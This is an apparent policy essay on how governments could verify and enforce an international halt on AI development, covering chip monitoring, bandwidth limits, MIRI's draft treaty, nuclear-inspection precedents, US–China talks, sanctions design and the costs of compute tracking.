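*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification, so that no single layer has to work perfectly. One is inside the chip, two use devices attached from outside, such as taps on network cables, and three rely on people. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, a cheat would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all six. But a state that can silence its engineers might defeat all three layers that rely on people at once, raising the chance of escape to 1 in 8. Much of the hardware for the other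 layers still has to be built or tested against attack.

Bandwidth limits are the most promising method for governments that have prepared little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. If these were H100s running a model with 500 billion parameters, they could produce at most about 128,000 tokens a second, which a link of 3 megabits a second could carry. At two bytes per parameter, one exchange of gradients over the same link would take a month. A training run with as many exchanges as DeepSeek-V3 needed would take more than 19,000 years.

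Newer training methods make bandwidth limits much less effective. If data centres synchronise every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, and round the numbers they send to 4 bits, communication for the whole training run would take about ten years. Sending only the largest twentieth of the changes could reduce this to about a year. Bandwidth limits might therefore be good enough for a halt of some months, during which governments could build something better. They would not, however, stop a data centre from generating the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on.

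Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements very soon if they had to. Most of the methods they studied require years of research, but they argue that inspectors with physical access can often do what the missing technology would have done. This is probably right for civilian data centres. But the technology matters most when a government refuses to admit foreign inspectors to a military site.

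### Halts that need little preparation

Inspectors can verify that a data centre is off without knowing anything about AI. They disconnect the power, seal the equipment and leave cameras and an electricity meter. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts, so if the meter shows 1 megawatt, no more than about 1,000 of them can be running. An owner who expelled the inspectors could probably restart within days, which makes the halt less frightening to agree to but easier to abandon.

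Destroying chips is harder to reverse, and destroyed chips need no monitoring. But destroying half of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would eliminate about $300 billion worth of hardware at that year's price of about $31,000 per H100, though newer chips cost less for the same computing power. If the stock kept growing tenfold every two years, factories would replace the lost half in about seven months, so destruction makes little sense unless production stops too.

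The two countries would also have to agree on what share of its chips each would destroy. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies had about one million, not counting smuggled chips. If both sides halved their stocks, the American companies would lose far more hardware but keep their 14-to-1 lead, so China would have good reason to reject the plan. If each side cut its stock to half a million, the American companies would have to destroy 96 per cent of their chips, which would give the United States good reason to refuse.

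Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has said that some deals of this kind would be easy to enforce. He is right about chips that inspectors can see, because inspectors can confirm in an afternoon that a data centre is switched off or that processors have been shredded. Hidden chips remain a problem, and each one becomes more valuable as the declared stock shrinks.

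MIRI's moratorium on chip production would need no inspectors inside data centres, but it would slow AI down without stopping it. If each year the world's stock of chips grows 3.2-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows more than ninefold. With no new chips it would still grow threefold a year, or about 2.7-fold if a tenth of the existing chips failed each year.

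The plan would also affect more than AI, because the factories that make AI chips use the same production lines for phone and computer processors. Closing them all would be easy to verify but would harm unrelated industries, and keeping some open would require inspectors inside. A moratorium would also deny China the chance to catch up in AI chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that Chinese buyers are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China is trying to build its own, and that he thinks China is probably many years behind.

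The value of preparing for a selective halt depends partly on how likely governments are to use the switch. Suppose a prepared government has a standing cost of 10 and a selective halt costs it another 100, while an unprepared one has a standing cost of 2 but a crude halt costs it another 300. Preparation is then cheaper on average if the chance of a halt is above 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with better ones. The calculation leaves out the risk that a government with only a crude switch hesitates until it is too late.

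### How MIRI's treaty would combine the two

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to achieve a selective halt but would begin with fairly crude checks. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to monitored data centres while the parties developed tamper-resistant features for the chips. As those features improved, the parties could allow more uses with fewer inspections.

The United States and China would be the initial members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The two countries could also keep gathering their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely entirely on a shared agency.

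The treaty divides new training runs into three bands:

- above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans them;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and monitoring;
- below 10^22 FLOP, developers are free to proceed.

These limits are low enough that companies could not again train DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24, although people could keep using both. Scher and colleagues chose conservative figures because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they would let the parties change the limits later.

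Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored data centre. A cluster that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the limit supports the ban on large runs quite well. But the same cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice every unapproved run between those two sizes.

Scher and colleagues propose phasing in the full treaty so that governments can start with measures that are useful for other reasons and test each other's good faith before accepting stricter ones. But a suspicious government would also learn from a published schedule how long it had to stockpile chips.

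The treaty's proponents think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though better AI or new training methods could weaken it. Because they want a halt, they may be too hopeful about how many existing chips inspectors could find. But they openly acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that inspections could leak secrets.

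### What nuclear inspections can teach

The START treaties are the best precedent for inspections between hostile states. The first, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. From 1988 to 2009, at first under an earlier treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk. American crews cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph.

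New START, which took effect in 2011, let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The two countries had completed 328 inspections when the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

Much of START's verification would carry over to a crude halt. Inspectors could watch the gates of chip factories, and destroyed chips are as easy to count as destroyed bombers. The covered warheads are also encouraging for a selective halt, since they show that a state can prove a number to its rival without revealing the details behind it. But a selective halt would also require inspectors to work out what chips were doing from hour to hour, which START inspectors did not have to do for missiles. Missiles have one purpose and belong to governments, whereas AI chips have thousands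 of lawful uses and mostly belong to companies.

Small violations also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so ten hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. Ten thousand hidden chips would be a tiny fraction of the world's stock but might be enough to train a dangerous model within a few years.

The history of START suggests that verification would be slow to arrange. Talks began in 1982, and the first treaty took effect in December 1994, although the United States and the Soviet Union already had decades of experience with satellites and earlier agreements. China has never been part of the START system. Inspections can also end much faster than they begin. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

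### Where US–China talks stand

By December 2026 the United States and China had begun a regular dialogue about AI, but neither had publicly proposed a way to verify a halt. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The channel could help in an emergency, because a government that had lost control of a system could warn its rival before the rival mistook the result for an attack. But it would not let either government check the other's account.

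Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests could eventually help them agree on when a halt is necessary.

Relations over chips were also getting worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in Southeast Asia to train their models. China called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can make a halt easier to verify by keeping chips in fewer countries. But the controls also make China less willing to cooperate, and encourage it to produce chips that American records don't cover.

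Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

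Neither government has responded to the calls for pacing by offering to slow down. Bessent said, "We must stay ahead," and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. But Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A crude halt might well destroy that much value, so Trump's condition is a reason to develop the tools for a selective one.

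Chinese officials sound more favourable to international rules, but they have not offered a slowdown either. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China would continue its dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). That could make it harder to start with a small council like the one MIRI proposes, although the two governments could agree on inspections first and take them to the UN later.

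The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither side appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami later in the month, where they could agree to a joint trial at one civilian data centre in each country, with inspectors counting the chips and testing bandwidth limits. The trial would show each government how much its inspectors could learn without seeing the other's secrets, and it would not commit either government to a halt.

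## Would a halt hold without penalties agreed in advance?

A halt could probably start without agreed penalties, because governments frightened enough to order one would also watch each other closely. Keeping it going would be harder once the fear faded. Penalties take much less time to arrange than chip monitoring, so governments could settle most of them while negotiating the halt. They shouldn't wait until somebody has cheated.

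### When does cheating pay?

Once a halt begins, a country that secretly keeps training can overtake rivals that have stopped. If the other countries catch it, a penalty can't undo the violation, and by imposing one they may lose trade or even the agreement itself. They may therefore prefer to forgive the cheat, and a country that expects forgiveness has little reason to obey. The enforcers face a commitment problem, because they would gain by binding themselves now to impose penalties that they will later prefer to avoid.

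Suppose a secret project is worth 100 to a state if it succeeds, and costs the state 20 if other countries find it and shut it down. If d is the chance that they do so and P is an added penalty, cheating pays when:

(1 − d) × 100 > d × (20 + P)

| Chance of detection and shutdown | Penalty needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 380 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | None |

With an even chance of detection and an agreed penalty of 120, cheating is worth −20 on average. But if governments still have to negotiate the penalty after the violation, the state might see only an even chance that they will impose it. The expected penalty if caught is then 60, and cheating is worth +10 on average.

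The enforcer's choice changes too. If sanctions would cost it 30 in lost trade and the warning to other possible cheats is worth 20, it loses 10 by imposing them, so it prefers to forgive. If the sanctions instead start automatically and blocking them would damage its reputation by 15, it prefers to let them go ahead, because it loses 10 rather than 15.

These numbers are invented, but they show why detection and penalties can partly replace each other. If dangerous clusters shrank and the chance of detection fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from 5 to 80. The value of cheating matters just as much. A government that expected its project to bring lasting military dominance might value success at 1,000. Deterring it would take a penalty of about 91, even with a 90 per cent chance of detection.

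### What could the penalties be?

A government can fine a company in its own country or revoke its licence to train AI models. The fines in the AI Kill Switch Act might not stop the richest developers, but losing a licence could. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a plan in which developers need a licence to train large models and cloud companies can refuse customers who lack one. A court can enforce such a rule, so the commitment problem is smaller than between states. But a government might still waive the penalty for a company it considers vital to national security.

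The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans, and allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if these measures fail. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. They also describe a plan in which countries that follow common AI standards restrict trade in AI products with those that don't.

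Cutting off chips would hurt a country without its own chip factories, though slowly, because the chips it already had would keep working. The United States has already imposed much of this penalty on China through export controls, so it can't use that part as a threat. The United States could recover some leverage by lifting a few controls in return for inspections, then threatening to restore them. China has penalties of its own, such as limits on rare-earth exports, which it imposed in 2025.

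### Can states stop each other without a treaty?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can already stop each other. No great power would let a rival build an AI strong enough to dominate it, so each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and both would hold back because they expected this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could start with covert interference in training runs and escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

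If this is right, governments have some power to force a halt without a chip register or a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that spies and military hackers already have the job of preparing such attacks.

In the example above, MAIM is the case with no added penalty, since the cheat loses only its project. Cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of finding and disabling the project is above five in six. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games the essay describes,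 American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one that suffers a successful attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Repeated sabotage would make a rival spend money on protection instead of research, and a rival that continued anyway would reveal its intentions. That is a reasonable case for using MAIM to slow a rival down, but a halt requires more than a slowdown.

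The critics also ask what would provoke an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja offer fully automated AI research as a red line for MAIM. They argue that even vague lines can deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But automated research is less obvious than a blackout. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal underrates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

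Automation also arrives gradually, so a rival may never take one step large enough to justify an attack. METR estimates that AI did most of the work behind Anthropic's recent speed-up, which is a big move towards automated research but doesn't show that the research is fully automated. Hendrycks and Khoja expect getting from full automation to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. MIRI notes that others think it could happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

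MAIM could also become more dangerous as companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. But most plans for a halt need tight security to prevent the theft of model weights, and that security will also keep out many saboteurs.

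In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller considers how a state could avert an attack on its AI programme. It could protect or conceal its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open about its work. The first two make MAIM less stable. Threatening to retaliate is also a weak deterrent to covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Mueller stresses that decisions depend on what leaders believe, so a false report that a rival was close to superintelligence could start a conflict as easily as a true one.

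Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with spying and lead to inspections later, but they accept that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". MAIM therefore shows at most that states could delay a rival's project without a treaty, and a stable version needs much of the machinery of an off switch. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which rivals can monitor more easily, but that also requires chip monitoring.

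### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which member states would have to pause an AI project if national AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but the institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China to join.

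A conditional treaty should appeal to people who want the ability to stop but not a pause today. Its main difficulty is uncertain evidence. Under the proposal, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but states must pause development only if the institutes determine that it does. The proposal doesn't specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for GPT-6 Astra. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe.

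Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade officials and the public. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with an AI's help. A positive result would be hard to dismiss, but such a trial could take months, during which training would continue.

The institutes also belong to governments. Secrecy may prevent them from examining foreign models closely, so each would have to accept the others' findings. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. An American institute that paused an American model would have to trust that its Chinese counterparts would be equally strict. The treaty makes member states responsible for enforcing a pause but sets no penalty for a state that ignores one.

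A fixed trigger avoids arguments about whether a particular model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would only have to establish how much computation a developer had used. But somebody still has to choose the number, and lower it as algorithms improve. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would begin regulating models at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

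The two designs differ most when the United States and China disagree. A fixed ban stays in force until both agree to relax it, whereas a design that requires a body to find a danger first lets training continue while they disagree. A compromise would keep the fixed limit but let the institutes exempt a model once they were convinced it was safe. Developers would then have to produce evidence of safety, and an inconclusive test would count against them.

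### What happened when sanctions returned to Iran?

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, disagreement in the UN Security Council would bring sanctions back rather than block them. The Council lifted its sanctions, but any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This mechanism, known as snapback, was a deliberate way round the veto, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only block a resolution to keep the old ones lifted.

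France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that on 19 September four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. Russia and China then tried and failed to delay the deadline. On 27 September six resolutions came back into force, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. The Council had passed them between 2006 and 2010, so it didn't have to negotiate new penalties.

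Snapback was less successful as a deterrent. In the German Mission to the UN's *Stakeout of the E3 ahead of the UN Security Council Closed Consultations* (2025), the three European governments said that Iran had been breaking its commitments since 2019. By that account, they waited about six years to use snapback. It was due to expire that October, and the approaching deadline probably explains the timing better than any new breach. The governments offered to extend the mechanism if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran also had less to lose than in 2015, because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions.

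States also disputed who had the right to use snapback. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, after leaving the deal, but the UN did not restore the sanctions. In 2025 Iran argued that the Europeans had lost the right too, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Iran refused to recognise the restored sanctions and moved to suspend an arrangement with international nuclear inspectors, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports.

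An AI agreement could copy the reversed vote. If the United States relaxed some chip controls in return for inspections, the controls could come back 30 days after a reported breach unless both sides agreed otherwise. Thirty days may be too long, though, since a country that expelled inspectors could restart its data centres within days. Expelling them should bring an immediate penalty. Sanctioning the United States or China would also cost far more than sanctioning Iran, and many countries might refuse to cut off such a large trading partner.

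### Would frightened leaders enforce a halt anyway?

Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to commit to harsh measures such as military force. But he thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. He also thinks weak enforcement can be reversed, whereas algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse.

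Fear of AI would also make cheating less attractive. Suppose the cheat in the example believes that a successful project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which it would lose 1,000. Success is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, and with an even chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter it falls from 80 to 25. If the cheat puts the risk at 10 per cent, success is worth −10 and it has no reason to cheat.

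Barnett's argument is strongest for the first months of a halt between governments that fear the same thing. It is weaker for countries that join under pressure from the United States and China, and for later leaders who weren't in office when the alarm began. A government may also fear AI in general but trust its own scientists. The Iranian case suggests that concern doesn't always lead to quick enforcement, since the European governments took the prospect of a nuclear-armed Iran very seriously and still spent years looking for an alternative to sanctions.

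Governments could therefore wait until they negotiate a halt to set the size of the penalties. But before the halt begins, they would need to agree on who can declare a breach and what happens if others dispute it. Otherwise, a country accused of a breach would help write the rules for its own case.

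## What does standing compute monitoring cost in ordinary times?

Registering large clusters of AI chips and checking chips' locations would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Inspecting what the chips are running would also cost much less than stopping them, but it could expose so many secrets that companies and governments might resist it almost as strongly as they would resist a pause.

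The four levels of monitoring place their burdens on different people.

| Level | Who does the work | What it reveals | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering large clusters | Owners of the biggest data centres | Where each cluster is and how powerful it is | A government department |
| Identifying cloud customers | Cloud companies and their resellers | Names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses | The cloud company, and the government if a customer trains a large model |
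| Chips that report their location | Chip designers, exporters and data centres | Roughly where each chip is | The designer or exporter, and the government if a chip seems to have moved |
| Inspecting workloads | Data centres and AI developers | What the chips are computing, possibly including code and data | Inspectors, who might work for a rival state |

### Hours and dollars

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large clusters and training runs. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total (Federal Register, 2024). SIIA (2024), a software trade group, calculated that this was about 333 hours per company. At an illustrative $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year.

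A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $700 million in computing power at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100. The reports would cost about 0.01 per cent of that. Even if officials had underestimated the work tenfold, the cost would hardly affect a frontier developer's budget.

SIIA still objected to quarterly reports. CCIA (2024), another technology trade group, asked for reporting to be reduced to once or twice a year, and for companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. Annual reports would be much less useful for a halt, because a three-month training run could begin and end between them.

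The EU's notice probably costs even less, since a developer sends only one for each model. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment doesn't estimate the cost of the rules on general-purpose models, because legislators added them later. Most of that cost will come from testing and securing models, which companies would have to do even if nobody monitored their chips.

Identifying cloud customers costs more because many more companies rent out computers than own huge clusters. Another Commerce proposal, also in the Federal Register (2024), would have made American cloud companies verify every foreign customer's identity and report those who trained large AI models. Officials expected it to affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The lower figures count only the main cloud providers, while the upper ones assume that every telecommunications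 reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which officials thought unlikely. About 99 per cent of those resellers have 500 or fewer employees.

Checking one customer would take about 20 minutes. Each company would also need about 274 hours to learn the rules and set up a system, and then 8 to 24 hours a year to review and certify it.

An off switch wouldn't need most of this. The proposal was mainly meant to catch hackers, so it covered anyone abroad who rented a server, even on a free trial. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million of rented computing power. A rule for customers who spend that much would spare most small hosts, and the big cloud companies probably already know who those customers are. But a customer could split its order among several companies, and better algorithms would lower the threshold.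 If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell tenfold a year, the spending threshold would drop to $14,000 after two years, which many ordinary businesses spend.

The published estimates for location checks are low but incomplete. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that the bill's mandate on private companies, a duty to answer the department's requests for information, would cost less than $214 million a year. That figure leaves out what exporters would spend on auditing chips or fitting them with trackers, because exporters already need licences and the law on mandates doesn't count the conditions of a licence.

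*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that supports such checks, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That seems plausible for the software, but it probably doesn't include investigating chips that fail to reply. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests remote video inspections as a cheaper alternative to site visits, though an owner could stage the video or fake it with AI. Congress may not consider the cost settled, since an amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website would order the government to analyse it.

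The cost of workload inspection is harder to estimate because much of the equipment is still unfinished. At $2 an hour per H100, a data centre with 100,000 H100s provides about $1.75 billion worth of computing a year. If inspectors re-ran 1 per cent of its work, that would cost about $17.5 million, plus their salaries and a secure place to work. A large AI company could afford that, so it would probably object mainly to what the inspectors might see.

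### Secrets and new points of attack

A register of clusters would be valuable to a spy. Commerce acknowledged that the information it planned to collect under the 2024 proposal was "extremely sensitive", yet companies were to send their first notices by email. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence, but this ban would not stop a leak or a hack.

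The cloud proposal would have exposed many more people. Providers would have had to collect the names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses of foreign customers, and keep verification records for two years. American customers would have been exempt, but a company can't tell who is American without asking everybody. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposal's effects on companies, on users who value their privacy, and on national security. Its privacy concern seems reasonable when a small host has to keep sensitive records about thousands of customers. That objection would be much weaker against a rule that covered only companies renting a thousand AI chips.

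Location checks reveal less, but some chips' locations are secret. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, Luke O'Grady warns that hackers who found a flaw in the checks could locate chips in military and other sensitive systems, and perhaps disrupt those chips. The flaw could remain in older chips for years. The extra components could also use power and slow the chips slightly.

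The risk of disruption depends on what the added feature can do. If a chip can only report its location, someone who steals its key can't use it to switch the chip off. A feature that lets the manufacturer disable the chip remotely is far more dangerous, because a hacker who took control of it could shut down thousands of machines at once.

Some location checks could also reveal less. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one in which systems confirm only that their neighbours are still beside them. The exporter learns that the systems have stayed together, but not exactly where they are. A smuggler could still evade this check by moving the whole group, though that is harder than moving a few chips.

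Monitoring people is a more serious intrusion. Barnett and colleagues' list of halt measures includes tracking leading AI researchers and monitoring their computers to check that they aren't doing forbidden work. Governments can register chips without doing either. But researchers might reasonably worry about workload inspection, since a record of every experiment on a company's cluster would also show what each researcher had been trying.

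### Nvidia's case against tracking

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by Nvidia's chief security officer David Reber Jr., argues that the company's chips do not and should not contain hidden controls. Nvidia's processors are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres, so people could be hurt if someone disabled them without the user's knowledge.

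Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that by August 2026 Nvidia was earning almost nothing from chip sales to Chinese data centres. It therefore has fewer Chinese sales to protect now, but buyers in other countries might also avoid a chip that Washington could turn off.

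Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill doesn't require what Nvidia objects to. *The Chip Security Act*, by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes the bill's provision that nothing in it should be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working in certain places. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would even let exporters comply through periodic site audits, or through certification by an American company that keeps secure control of its chips. The safety of hospital scanners, though a good argument against remote shutdown, has little bearing on audits.

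Nvidia and its allies also question whether tracking is necessary or practical. In October Nvidia called the known smuggling insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's stock at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia has not confirmed it.

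Nvidia's recent behaviour supports Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where those chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. So tracking is practical for customers who cooperate, though smugglers would try to fool the system or refuse to use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that owners could defeat software checks, but argues that the checks would still deter large projects because they would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

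### What the Clipper chip shows

O'Grady compares location checks to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while still letting police listen in. Each encrypted message carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that officials could use to recover the message's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the chip. Only one commercial phone ever used it, and it lost its political support.

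The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let users lock the police out. O'Grady wrongly writes that it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The chip accepted an access field if it passed a 16-bit check, so roughly one random forgery in 65,000 would work. A user could keep trying until one did, then make encrypted calls that officials couldn't open. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will evade monitoring than that monitoring will let hackers in.

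Clipper also gave the government access to the content of private conversations, while a location check reveals only where a machine is. The government planned to keep the keys to decrypt every Clipper chip's messages, so anyone who stole them could have listened to many people. A location check doesn't need a store of keys, because each chip's private key can stay inside the chip.

Buyers could easily reject Clipper because they had other ways to encrypt their calls. AI developers have fewer alternatives to American chips, but O'Grady warns that intrusive features could send foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. A rule meant to improve monitoring would then leave more of the world's chips outside the American system.

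Workload inspection is much closer to Clipper, because inspectors might see the content of what people run on the chips. It would need to protect that content from the inspectors as well as hackers.

### Proving a fact without showing the work

A company could in principle prove that a job stayed below a compute limit without revealing the code, the data or the model. One method combines several techniques that Scher and Thiergart describe. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted and can prove which program it is running.

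1. While the job runs, the data centre records what the chips do and saves occasional snapshots of their memory. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint is a short number that would change if anyone altered the record, but it doesn't reveal what the record says.
2. The company and the inspectors agree on a checking program, and both sides read its code. The program will repeat randomly chosen parts of the job, compare the results with the snapshots and add up the computation.
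3. The company loads its encrypted records into the trusted execution environment, which runs the program. Neither the inspectors nor the machine's operator can look inside.
4. The processor signs a statement identifying the program and the fingerprints of the records it used. The inspectors confirm that these match the program they approved and the fingerprints they already hold.
5. The program gives a single answer: either the job stayed below the limit or it did not.

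The inspectors learn very little beyond that answer. But the method covers only declared jobs, so they would still need to account for compute and search for hidden chips.

Some of the technology is already on sale in Nvidia's recent chips, which have a form of trusted execution environment. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of such checks to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state. An American regulator could probably rely on the method sooner than a foreign government could, because a company caught tampering with its own chips would face prosecution. China would also have to trust a signature from a processor designed in the United States.

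### Who would control the system?

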